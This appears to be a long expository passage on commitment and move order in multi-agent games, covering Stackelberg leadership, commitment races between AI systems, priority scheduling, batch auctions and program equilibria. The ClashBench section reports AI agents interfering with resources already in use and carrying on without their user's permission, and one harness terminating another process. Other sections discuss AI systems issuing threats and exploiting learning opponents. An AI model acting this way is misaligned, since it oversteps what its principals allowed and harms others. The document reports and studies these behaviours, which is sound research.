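Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. A seller's best reply to a rival's price of *q* is to charge 3 + *q*/4, so when they set prices at the same time, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

If one seller commits first, it knows that the other will charge 3 + *p*/4, so its profit is *p*(15 − 1.75*p*), which is highest at a price of about 4.29. The follower then charges about 4.07. The leader earns 32.1 and the follower 33.2. As in Brown and MacKay's example of a slow and a fast seller, both sellers gain at their customers' expense, and the one with the lower price gains more.

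The payoffs from three of the games so far show how much the value of leading can vary:

| Game | Each side under simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Stackelberg's firms (millions) | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Two sellers setting prices | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 |

How much an agent should spend to become the leader depends on what will happen if it doesn't lead. In the server game, leading is worth 2 more than simultaneous play and 3 more than following. In the pricing game, leading earns about 0.14 more than simultaneous play but about 1 less than following. A principal that pays for a commitment device in the pricing game could easily spend more than it gains from leading.

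Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that in a large class of games the follower earns either more than the leader, as in the pricing game, or less than it would under simultaneous play, as in the quantity game. The game must treat both players alike and have a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium. A player's payoff from its best reply must also either always rise or always fall as the opponent's choice increases. An earlier version, von Stengel (2003), notes that this result makes it difficult for the players to agree on who moves first, since both want the same role.

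It is therefore more useful for a designer to know whether the follower gains or loses compared with simultaneous play than to know how much the leader gains. If the follower loses, the order of moves partly transfers value from the follower's principal to the leader's, and the follower's principal has reason to resist it. If the follower gains, both principals can accept the order, and the remaining concern is how it affects people outside the game.

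### When the leader can only commit partly

Many commitments only narrow an agent's choices. A firm that builds a factory rules out some levels of output but doesn't fix one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models a leader that publicly picks a range of actions from a menu, then chooses an action within it at the same time as the follower acts.

In their main example, two firms choose quantities *x* and *y*, and the leader's profit is *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². The follower's profit has the same form. The menu makes a large difference:

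| What the leader can commit to | Leader makes | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Any exact quantity | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Below 1.5" or "1.5 and above" | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| "Above 1/8, up to 1/3" or "anything else" | 1/3 | 0.08 |

With the last menu, a limited ability to commit can leave the leader worse off than having none. Suppose the leader picks "anything else" and the follower expects it to make only 1/8 of a unit. The follower then makes about 0.73 units. The leader's best response would be about 0.23, but it has just ruled that quantity out, and 1/8 is the best of what remains. The follower's expectation is therefore correct, and the leader earns 0.02. To avoid this, the leader picks the narrow range and earns 0.08, which is less than the simultaneous payoff of 0.12. The same menu also has a second equilibrium in which the leader does get 0.12.

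Bizzotto and colleagues proved that the leader always earns at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play if the menu divides its options into intervals that don't overlap. A choice between spending below a threshold and spending above it meets this condition. If the menu has gaps or overlaps, the leader can earn less, unless it is also free to commit to nothing. The same analysis applies when the leader chooses an exact action but the follower learns only which range it falls in, so a vague report of a commitment can harm the leader as much as a vague commitment.

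### When the follower's preferences are unknown

All these calculations require the follower's payoffs, which a rival's principal has little reason to reveal. In the server game, suppose some versions of B never Yield because their principals penalise yielding, and let *z* be the probability of meeting one. A's expected payoff from committing to Insist is then 4(1 − *z*), since it collides with every stubborn B. Insist is still A's best commitment if *z* is below one half. Between one half and five sixths, A does better to commit to Insisting just over half the time, and above five sixths it should commit to Yield. A principal that believes *z* is 10% when it is 60% expects 3.6 from Insisting but gets 1.6 on average.

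A could try to learn what B wants by committing to different odds and watching how B replies. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader that starts with no knowledge of the follower's payoffs and faces a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round. It measures the leader's regret, which is how much less the leader earns in total than if it had made the best commitment from the start. Earlier work assumed that the leader knew the payoffs of every possible type.

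If the leader sees only the follower's actions, its shortfall can be enormous in the worst case. In some games with few actions and few types, the leader earns something only if it commits to odds within a tiny region, and all attempts outside that region look the same to it. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers, the shortfall can reach the order of 2⁶⁴. If the leader also learns which type it faced after each round, the shortfall grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The algorithm that achieves this estimates how common each type is, maps which odds produce which replies, discards the commitments that are clearly worse, and then repeats these steps with half the tolerance for error.

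The negative result concerns specially built games, and an ordinary negotiation may be much easier to learn. But it shows that a record of a rival's past actions, however long, may not be enough. Knowing whom the rival represented each time could be more useful.

### Leading an opponent that learns

Consistent behaviour can replace a visible commitment when the leader's opponent learns from experience. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a player in a repeated game against a no-regret learner can always secure at least its Stackelberg payoff on average. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best single action in hindsight.

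Suppose the first player in Conitzer's game makes no announcement and plays Up at random in 45% of rounds. The learner finds that Right has been paying 0.55 and Left 0.45, so it moves to Right, and the first player earns about 2.45 per round. The first player would gain by switching to Up in any single round, but it doesn't need a commitment device to prevent this, because too many switches would change the record the learner works from. As in the earlier cases of slow updating, the agent that keeps its strategy fixed leads the one that adapts. Unlike the extortion strategies for repeated games discussed later, this strategy involves no threat.

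The first player can also manipulate some learners through timing. A mean-based learner mostly plays whichever action has the highest average payoff so far. Suppose the first player plays Down for the first half of a long game and Up for the second half. Right builds up a large enough lead in the first half that the learner keeps playing it until the end, even though Right earns it nothing in the second half. The first player earns 2 per round in the first half and 3 in the second, an average of 2.5. The learner averages 0.5. It would have earned the same by playing either action throughout, so it has no regret by its own standard.

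In this game the trick earns only the Stackelberg payoff. Deng and colleagues proved that nobody can do better against a learner with two actions, but that a player can sometimes earn more against a mean-based learner with more than two. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the other player can get the Stackelberg payoff but no more. Such a learner also does at least as well as if it had replaced any one of its actions with another every time it used it. A principal that has to deploy a learning agent can therefore choose this kind to limit how far a patient opponent exploits it, though the agent may still end up as a follower.

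*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) later narrowed the result with an example in which the first player faces two learners and earns strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff. The first player can still secure the payoff from a version of the game in which the learners answer its commitment with a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

The first player also has to know which odds to aim for. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that it can discover them during play, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of best replies it needs to observe. In one family of games, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially against mean-based learners. An opponent that already knows the game can exploit a mean-based learner more easily, but one that doesn't may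 need much longer to learn how. Publishing the learner's payoffs removes this protection because the opponent no longer has to discover them through play.

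## Fixing the order in which agents commit

When committing first benefits an agent and nobody sets the order, each agent has a reason to commit before the other. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this can lead agents to make commitments they would have rejected after more thought, and that two such commitments can lock both sides into a disaster.

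### Kokotajlo's argument and the replies

Kokotajlo's argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore history, including whether someone else's bad behaviour created the choice in front of them. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls the other. For example, in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

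"First" here means earlier in an agent's thinking about its rival, not earlier in clock time. As each agent thinks, it learns about the other and adapts its choices to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought much about its rival, but that is also when it knows least about the commitment's consequences.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the systems, A and B, have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky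 solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could use twice as much. If A is committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 117 hours, and they fight even though both meant to be fair.

Kokotajlo described his claims as "weakly held". He says the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, but does not say that such commitments are the likely outcome.

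Kokotajlo argues that capable agents may commit early even if they see the danger. Agents as a group gain from learning more before they commit, but each one gains individually by committing before the others. He also argues that threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, may be more common among AI systems. Software can adopt a drastic commitment through a change of code, and others will find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. Besides, people do fight, especially where no authority governs them.

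One reader of the essay objected that binding oneself is a serious sacrifice, because it gives up the flexibility to respond to surprises. People can break their oaths, so an agent that cannot should be far more reluctant to swear one. On this view, knowledge decides the race rather than timing, because the agent that best predicts the consequences of a commitment loses least by making it, and stronger agents will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed that knowledge matters but denied that more of it always brings more power. Suppose A knows nothing about B and binds itself to Insist on the server. If B knows A well enough to foresee this, and cares only about consequences, B Yields and gets 1. B would have been better off if A had known that B could not foresee anything, much as Poulsen's participants gained by refusing to look at the other person's demand.

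Kokotajlo is more hopeful in his later comments. Bullying is worthwhile only if the other agents are likely to give in, and many real agents will have learned or evolved a refusal to be exploited. Agents could also put off thinking about their rivals' possible commitments until they have worked out good rules for bargaining. He expects advanced AI systems to handle such conflicts at least as well as people do, though he still treats the problem as a priority.

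Another researcher doubted that refusing to be exploited solves the problem, because the would-be exploiters can reason in the same way. If they think they will lose bargaining power by compromising, they will also refuse, and neither side will give in. Kokotajlo largely agreed that an agent that never gives in can still be badly hurt, even though it cannot be exploited. They still disagree about how many agents of each kind there will be, and neither has data on that.

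### What a race costs in the server game

Suppose each agent can either commit to Insist or wait, without seeing the other's choice. If only one commits, the other sees the commitment and Yields. If both wait, they play the equilibrium in which each Insists half the time and earns 2 on average.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

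In the earlier timing game, two agents that both moved early could still choose either action, so each earned 2. Here both must play Insist, so each earns nothing.

If B commits with probability *q*, A expects 4(1 − *q*) from committing and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q* from waiting. These are equal when *q* is 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each agent commits two thirds of the time and earns an average of 4/3, or about 1.33. Both agents commit, and so collide, in 4/9 of meetings. Both wait in another 1/9, and a quarter of those meetings also end in a collision, so 17/36 of all meetings, or about 47%, end in a collision.

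A designer could instead toss a coin to decide who leads:

| Arrangement | A's average | B's average | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent can commit | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Race to commit | 1.33 | 1.33 | 47% |
| Coin toss for leadership | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| A always leads | 4 | 1 | 0% |

Letting both agents commit, with no rule about who goes first, cuts each agent's payoff by a third and nearly doubles the collisions. Both do better with the coin toss than in a race to commit. Under a permanent order, the follower always gets 1, which is less than it would expect from the race. B has to lead in at least one meeting in nine to do as well as in the race, and in at least one in three to do as well as if neither agent could commit. An order that always favours the same side therefore gives the other side's principal a reason to break it.

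The coin toss also has a drawback that does not appear in the server game. Suppose each agent loses 8 in a collision instead of getting nothing. Agents that cannot commit then Insist only 10% of the time, collide in 1% of meetings, and earn 2.8 each. In a race, each agent commits about 12% of the time, they collide in about 2.2% of meetings, and each earns 2.59. With the coin toss, each still earns 2.5, because the toss prevents every collision but also prevents the frequent meetings in which both Yield and earn 3. A designer who cares only about the agents' average payoffs would do better not to impose the toss, while one who has to protect bystanders from collisions may still prefer it.

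### Asking for commitments one decision at a time

Tossing a coin requires no knowledge of what the agents want. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) asked how much more a mediator could achieve without that knowledge. They studied games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. The mediator knows who chooses at each point in the game and what the options are, but not the payoffs. Before play starts, it goes through the decision points in a fixed order and invites the player who would choose at each one to commit to an option. Players see all earlier commitments and may decline to make their own. The mediator then enforces the commitments they made.

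With two players, the result is always efficient if the mediator uses a depth-first order. Efficient means that no other outcome is better for both players. In a depth-first order, each decision point comes immediately after all the points that could follow it in play, so the mediator starts near the end of the game and works back to the first move.

The server game becomes a game of this kind if A chooses openly before B. Without the mediator, A Insists, B Yields and A gets 4. With the mediator, B commits first, separately for each of A's possible moves, and commits to Insist in both cases. A can now get 0 by Insisting or 1 by Yielding, so it Yields and B gets 4. The procedure again prevents a collision, but it reverses who benefits. Every outcome of the server game except the collision is efficient, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular split. Although Arieli and colleagues call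 these commitments unconditional, B's commitment to Insist if A Insists works as a threat, so any ordering rule also needs the check for extortion described later.

Sometimes two depth-first orders exist and favour different players. In one of the paper's examples, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 2 under one order, and the payoffs are reversed under the other. A mediator who chose the order without knowing the payoffs would unknowingly decide which player gets more.

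Other orders can hurt both players. In another example, the first player chooses left or right, and the second then chooses between two outcomes:

| First player's move | Second player's options |
|---|---|
| Left | 1, 4 or 3, 3 |
| Right | 0, 0 or 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks the first player to commit before the second, the first player commits to Right. If it declined, the second would commit to the options worth 4 and 0 to itself, leaving the first to choose between 1 and 0. The second player then picks the outcome worth 2 to each player, although one worth 3 to each was available. A depth-first order gives the first player 1 and the second 4. This is efficient, but the first player does worse than with the inefficient 2 each.

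Arieli and colleagues also showed that the step-by-step procedure matters. If both players commit at the same time, or if each commits to its whole plan in one go, some two-player games have only inefficient equilibrium outcomes.

The guarantee fails with four or more players. Arieli and colleagues constructed a four-player game structure in which every possible order gives an inefficient result for some set of payoffs. In the example behind the proof, the third player could commit to an outcome that pays everyone 3, but commits to one that pays everyone 1 so that it can still deter the fourth player. The fourth player can offer the others an outcome in which each of them gets 4 and the third player loses 3. The third player can deter this by promising to respond with an outcome that hurts the fourth, but that response works only if the first player prefers it to the alternative. The first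 player prefers it to a payoff of 1, but not to a payoff of 3.

The paper did not settle the case of three players. There is also an exception for games in which each player in turn can only end the game or pass it on. In these games, asking for commitments from the last decision back to the first always gives an efficient result, regardless of the number of players. In other games, a designer with four or more agents needs to know something about their payoffs to choose a good order.

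The best order can also depend on whether the designer wants to protect agents from bad outcomes or make the best outcome achievable. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed adviser and a less informed decision-maker, both of whom can promise payments that depend on what happens. A shopkeeper might promise a refund if a product turns out to be faulty, or a customer might promise a technician a tip for a successful repair. If the adviser commits first, total welfare never falls below what the best single decision would achieve without advice, but the most efficient outcome may be unachievable. If the decision-maker commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but the worst equilibrium may be worse than it would be without commitments. If they commit at the same time, some equilibria are worse than every equilibrium of the game without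 commitments.

### Games in which the order makes no difference

A designer can instead try to build an interaction in which the order doesn't matter. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can commit beforehand, in any order. Their "absolute" commitments are irrevocable and may depend on the content of other players' commitments. The server game is not Stackelberg resilient, since whoever commits first gets the payoff of 4.

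Two escrow systems for online sales show how easily a designer can miss the problem. Both hold the buyer's payment while the sale goes through, and both work as intended if nobody can commit in advance. In the first, the buyer and seller also each pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the system automatically checks the item. A buyer who complained falsely loses its deposit, which does not go to the seller.

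Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. An honest sale leaves the buyer 40 better off. A seller who commits first can announce that it will send the right item only if the buyer has committed to disputing the delivery. The buyer gains 20 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so it files a false complaint and loses its deposit.

The seller has only a weak motive for this attack. In Landis and Schwartzbach's model, the seller earns the same from the attack as from an honest sale, so they assume a seller willing to harm the buyer when it loses nothing by doing so. But someone would find the flaw only by checking what happens if the seller can commit first. The second system, which uses an outside judge to settle disputes, is resilient. The judge is sometimes wrong, so a seller that provokes a false complaint risks losing the case, and the conditions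 on the deposits make the threat ineffective.

A designer can quickly check whether a game is resilient to commitments if it has two players who move in turn and see each other's moves. In general, the check is computationally hard. A game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit remains resilient when fewer can, so the designer doesn't have to check those cases separately. If the game is not resilient, the designer has to change its rules or control the order of commitments, which on a blockchain depends on the order of transactions.

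### Choosing the order for many agents

If the designer does know what the agents want, it can search for the order with the best total result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, give an example in which both agents benefit from the right choice of leader:

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
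| **A plays Up** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays Down** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If A leads, it plays Up, B answers with Left, and each gets 40. If B leads, it plays Right and each gets 20, because A would answer Left with Down and leave B with nothing. Unlike in the server game, both principals should prefer that A leads. Liu and colleagues argue that when actions vary continuously, changing the order usually changes the equilibrium. For the equilibrium to stay the same, one set of choices would have to satisfy the optimality conditions of both orders, which means twice as many equations as there are choices to adjust.

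The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of agents, and eight agents can commit in 40,320 different orders. *Who Plays First?* (Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, 2024) presents a search method called Branch and Play for robots that have to avoid one another. Each robot plans its route around the routes of those ahead of it in the order. The method builds up an order from the front and estimates the lowest total cost that any completion of it could have. It drops a partial order when this estimate is higher than the cost of a complete order it has found. It also saves work by ignoring the relative order of robots whose routes don't conflict.

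Hu and colleagues tested the method in simulated air traffic control, where aircraft started on collision courses. They ran 100 trials for each method and each number of aircraft. The results for six aircraft were:

| How the order was set | Average total cost | Time until last arrival | Trials over 55 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order (approximate Nash equilibrium) | 8.73 | 50.9 s | 96% |
| At random | 2.55 | 33.6 s | 20% |
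| First come, first served | 2.43 | 31.8 s | 9% |
| Branch and Play | 2.00 | 22.2 s | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from having any order at all. A random order achieved about 92% of Branch and Play's cost reduction, although the comparison is imperfect because the aircraft without an order also used a different planning method. With four or five aircraft, first come, first served did about as well as a random order. In one trial with eight, it caused so much congestion that three low-priority aircraft had to turn round and leave the zone, and the last aircraft arrived after 34.5 seconds instead of 21.8. A rule that rewards arriving early can therefore encourage a race without producing an especially good order.

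Hu and colleagues also ran the method on small delivery trucks at a model roundabout. It made one truck yield to two others that were about to enter, contrary to the usual traffic rules, because this saved time for the group. This is no problem if one company owns all the trucks, but if different companies own them, the owner of the delayed truck may ask why it should accept the decision. The regulator can give some agents' costs more weight or minimise the worst individual cost instead of the total, but someone has to choose between these goals. In the server game, the total is 5 whichever agent leads, so minimising total cost doesn't determine which agent should lead.

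Branch and Play needs to know each agent's costs, and it covers only agents that affect each other solely through the risk of collision. If priority depends on costs that owners report, the owners have a reason to exaggerate them. Liu and colleagues add that the method relies on planning and search rules that people have to design for each application. Their alternative trains a separate policy to pick the order as the situation changes, and it outperformed standard methods on simulated robot-control tasks. It removes some of the manual work but doesn't solve the problem of owners with conflicting interests.

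### Removing the value of speed

Financial exchanges have faced a race of this kind for years. Most process orders one at a time as they arrive, so when public news raises the value of a share, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws the offer. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used exchange data recorded to the millisecond and found that competition had raised the speed traders needed to exploit these opportunities but had not reduced their size or frequency.

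One proposal is to collect orders over short intervals, such as 100 milliseconds, and process each batch in a single auction at one price. Under continuous trading, a trader that reacts to news one millisecond faster than its rival always gets its order in first. With 100-millisecond batches and news arriving at a random moment, that extra speed matters only about 1% of the time, when the faster order makes it into a batch and the slower one misses it. Otherwise both orders enter the same auction, and the traders have to compete on price. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, also mentions intervals of 10 milliseconds, which is still a long time for a computer.

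Batching alone would not help with the server, because two commitments to Insist could land in the same batch and collide. The operator also needs a rule for choosing between them, such as tossing a coin or auctioning the right to lead. Leading is worth 3 more than following, so if the auction's winner pays the operator, competition pushes the price up to 3. Both agents then end up with 1, less than they would get from racing. If the winner pays the loser instead, a price of 1.5 leaves each with 2.5, which equals the average from a coin toss but without the risk.

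Batching works only if the agents have to commit through the venue that does it. It also removes only small differences in speed, so an agent that bound itself last week still leads if its rival knows about the commitment. Batching also doesn't affect the order in Kokotajlo's sense, which depends on what each agent knew about the other when it committed.

### Letting agents take commitments back

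A proposal called the boomerang protocol accepts that agents will race and tries to make the result less dangerous. It takes its name from a version of Chicken in which the steering wheel comes back after a driver throws it out, giving the driver one last chance to catch it. It has three basic rules:

- Every commitment is provisional for a fixed period after its publication, and its maker can withdraw it during that time.
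- Before the period ends, the maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment and opens it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so telling a rival about it is risky.
- A decision can depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes final first.

Suppose the provisional period is one minute. A publishes a commitment to Insist, and B publishes the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's. In an ordinary race they would collide. Under the protocol, both can see that A was first, and only B can make its decision depend on the other's. B submits "withdraw if A keeps its commitment", A submits "keep", and the result is 4 for A and 1 for B.

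A fourth rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. A may make its decision depend on a later commitment by B if B permits this. B could offer to share the server and pay A 1.5 if A withdraws. Both would then Yield, leaving A with 4.5 instead of 4 and B with 1.5 instead of 1.

The protocol doesn't force B to back down. B could keep its commitment and hope that A withdraws, especially if it wants a reputation for ruthlessness. According to the proposal itself, an agent could also get round the sealing rule by announcing its decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to seal and submit it, so that rivals would believe the announcement before the period ended. The first agent to publish still gets the 4, so the protocol makes the race safer but no fairer. Choosing the order within each batch at random would remove this reward for speed.

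The proposal depends on a system that records commitments and establishes when each one was published. Agents must also find it easier or more convincing to commit there than anywhere else, which is the hardest problem according to the proposal. The suggested solution is to start with a few of the most important participants and have them penalise commitments made outside the system. But penalising is a burden that each participant would prefer to leave to the others.

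### Who would have to enforce the order

Agents can't be relied on to respect an order just because they understand it. *ClashBench* (2026) tested AI agents whose tasks needed a resource that something else was already using. Under the default conditions, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They did so in 77.7% of the runs in which they deliberately interfered with the existing use of the resource. Agents often told their user about the conflict but carried on without waiting for permission.

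The agents' behaviour also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In one conflict, Claude Code refused to shut down the existing process without authorisation, while OpenCode sent it a signal to terminate. Although these agents found a resource occupied and had not negotiated over it, the results are a good reason not to rely on agents to follow "first come, first served" on their own.

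When the agents have different owners, neither owner is a good enforcer of the order, because each gains if its own agent commits first. The natural enforcer is whoever controls the resource both agents want, such as the server's host, the exchange or the air traffic controller. If nobody controls it, the owners need a contract or a shared platform that can penalise violations.

Some arrangements need more enforcement than others. Myerson pointed out that a coin toss that both sides accept needs none, whereas the mediator in Arieli and colleagues' procedure may have to hold an agent to a choice that hurts everyone. The enforcer's own commitments also need limits. Hammond and colleagues warn that in a large network, commitments triggered by a few agents could set off further commitments and spread the damage.

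The hardest part is handling commitments agents made before reaching the venue. Suppose A's principal has frozen A's code so that A always Insists, and B knows this. Even if the coin toss makes B the leader, B does better to Yield, so A gets 4 however the coin lands. The host can prevent this by controlling access to the server instead of just announcing who leads. If the host gives the hour to the winner of the toss and rejects all other requests, A's frozen code no longer gives B a reason to Yield.

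## Letting agents commit at the same time through conditional programs

Enforcing an order of commitment usually favours one side, and in some games having a leader doesn't help anyone. In a program game, both sides instead commit at the same time, each to a program that can read or run the other's program before it acts. Neither side leads, because each side's action depends on the program the other has submitted.

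### Programs that recognise their own copy

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and earn 0, although both would earn 2 by cooperating. Leading with an unconditional commitment doesn't help, because the follower defects whatever the leader commits to. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is therefore also 0.

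Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that conditional programs can change this. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to mine, otherwise defect", which Duclaux and colleagues call CliqueBot. It works as follows:

1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so each player earns 2.
2. If A had submitted any other program, B's copy of CliqueBot would have found a mismatch and defected.
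3. Against a defector, A can earn at most 0, so switching would cost A at least 2.

The same holds for B, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Each program only compares text, so it doesn't have to predict what the other will do.

These programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) calls this kind of cooperation fragile, because any difference in the code leads to defection. Two companies that both want to cooperate but write their own software would each earn 0.

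### Cooperation between different programs

Programs can avoid this problem by checking what the other program will do rather than how its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

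DupocBot cooperates with its own copy, provided the limit on proof length is large enough. The reasoning looks circular, since each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement itself. The statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" meets this condition. It follows from the code that if a short enough proof of the statement exists, the search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The statement is therefore provable, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

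DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other side will cooperate too, so nobody can exploit it if the proof system never proves anything false. CupodBot, a similar program with a different default, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect, and it can be exploited. Duclaux and colleagues showed that DupocBot exploits CupodBot when the two meet, at least for the proof system they defined. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so by symmetry they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and earns 3 while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

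A program could also run the other program to predict its move. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) with a program that sometimes cooperates without simulating anything. For example, it might do so 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate how the other program would play against it and copy that move. When two such programs meet, each chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

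The small chance of stopping hardly weakens the incentive to cooperate. In the game above, a program that cooperates with probability *q* against this one earns 0.15 + 1.85*q* on average. Always cooperating therefore earns 2, and always defecting earns 0.15. Cooperating remains the better choice as long as the chance of stopping is below two thirds. Unlike DupocBot, the program loses a little to a constant defector, because it still cooperates 5% of the time.

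### What conditional commitments can achieve

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved how much two players can achieve with commitments like these. Let *u*₁ be player 1's payoff, *a*₁ its action and *σ*₂ the odds with which player 2 chooses among its own actions. The lowest payoff that player 2 can force on player 1 is

*v*₁ = min over *σ*₂ of max over *a*₁ of *u*₁(*a*₁, *σ*₂),

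and *v*₂ is the same for player 2. Let *F* be the set of average payoff pairs that the players could reach by choosing outcomes together, with any odds. For every pair (*x*₁, *x*₂) in *F* with *x*₁ ≥ *v*₁ and *x*₂ ≥ *v*₂, the commitment game has an equilibrium that pays exactly (*x*₁, *x*₂). In words, conditional commitments can support any possible result that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, since either player may play the original game without making one.

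In the server game, *v* is 1 for both agents, because an agent facing a constant Insister can still Yield and get 1. The theorem therefore allows payoffs of 3 each, 4 for one agent and 1 for the other, and everything between these. It also allows a wasteful result of 1 each. Conditional commitments make the good outcomes possible but don't determine which outcome the agents reach.

This is a bigger problem in the server game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each principal can submit one of three programs: always Insist, always Yield, or a matching program that Yields to an identical program and Insists against any other.

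| | B always Insists | B always Yields | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always Insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A always Yields** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A matches** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two matching programs form an equilibrium in which each agent gets 3. But the original equilibria, in which one agent always Insists and the other always Yields, also remain. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if neither player randomizes in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium.

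The matching program does at least as well against every program in the table as always Insisting does, and it does better against its own copy. A principal that intends to Insist therefore loses nothing against these programs by making an exception for copies of its own program.

However, a principal can also write a conditional program that favours itself. A's program could Yield half the time if B's program always Yields to it, and Insist against every other program. If B submits such a program, A averages 3.5 and B averages 2, and neither can gain by switching. B can write the mirror image of A's program, which gives B the 3.5 if A's program always Yields to it. If both submit the version that favours them, neither program meets the other's condition, so both Insist and both get 0. Kokotajlo's two systems with different ideas of fairness fail in the same way.

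In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with mismatched programs earn 0, the same as they would without programs. In the server game, they also earn 0, but random play would have earned them an average of 2. Conditional programs can therefore leave players worse off if their principals haven't agreed on which ones to use. Safe Pareto improvements, covered later, are one attempt to reduce the harm from such failures.

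### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, giving up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do. They proved that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation allows equilibria that are better for both players.

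For example, suppose A can hire B's agent or walk away. If A hires and B works honestly, each gets 2. If B cheats, A loses 4 and B gets 3. If A walks away, both get 0. Without simulation, B would cheat if hired, so A walks away. Now suppose A can run B's program before deciding, which reduces A's payoff by 0.5. In one equilibrium, B submits an honest program 87.5% of the time, and A runs it first in a third of cases and hires without running it in the rest. A averages 1.25 and B averages 2.

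B must still cheat occasionally in this equilibrium, because A would stop checking if B were always honest. The old equilibrium, in which A walks away because B would cheat, also still exists.

Simulation can also make a threat credible. Suppose a target can pay 3 or refuse. A threatener can then attack, which makes the threatener lose 1 and the target lose 10. Without commitment, the target can refuse safely, because the threatener would gain nothing by attacking. But if the target automatically runs the threatener's program and finds that it attacks whenever the target refuses, paying 3 is better than losing 10. The threatener therefore benefits from being predictable. If the threatener knows that the target will never run its program, it has no reason to write one that attacks after a refusal.

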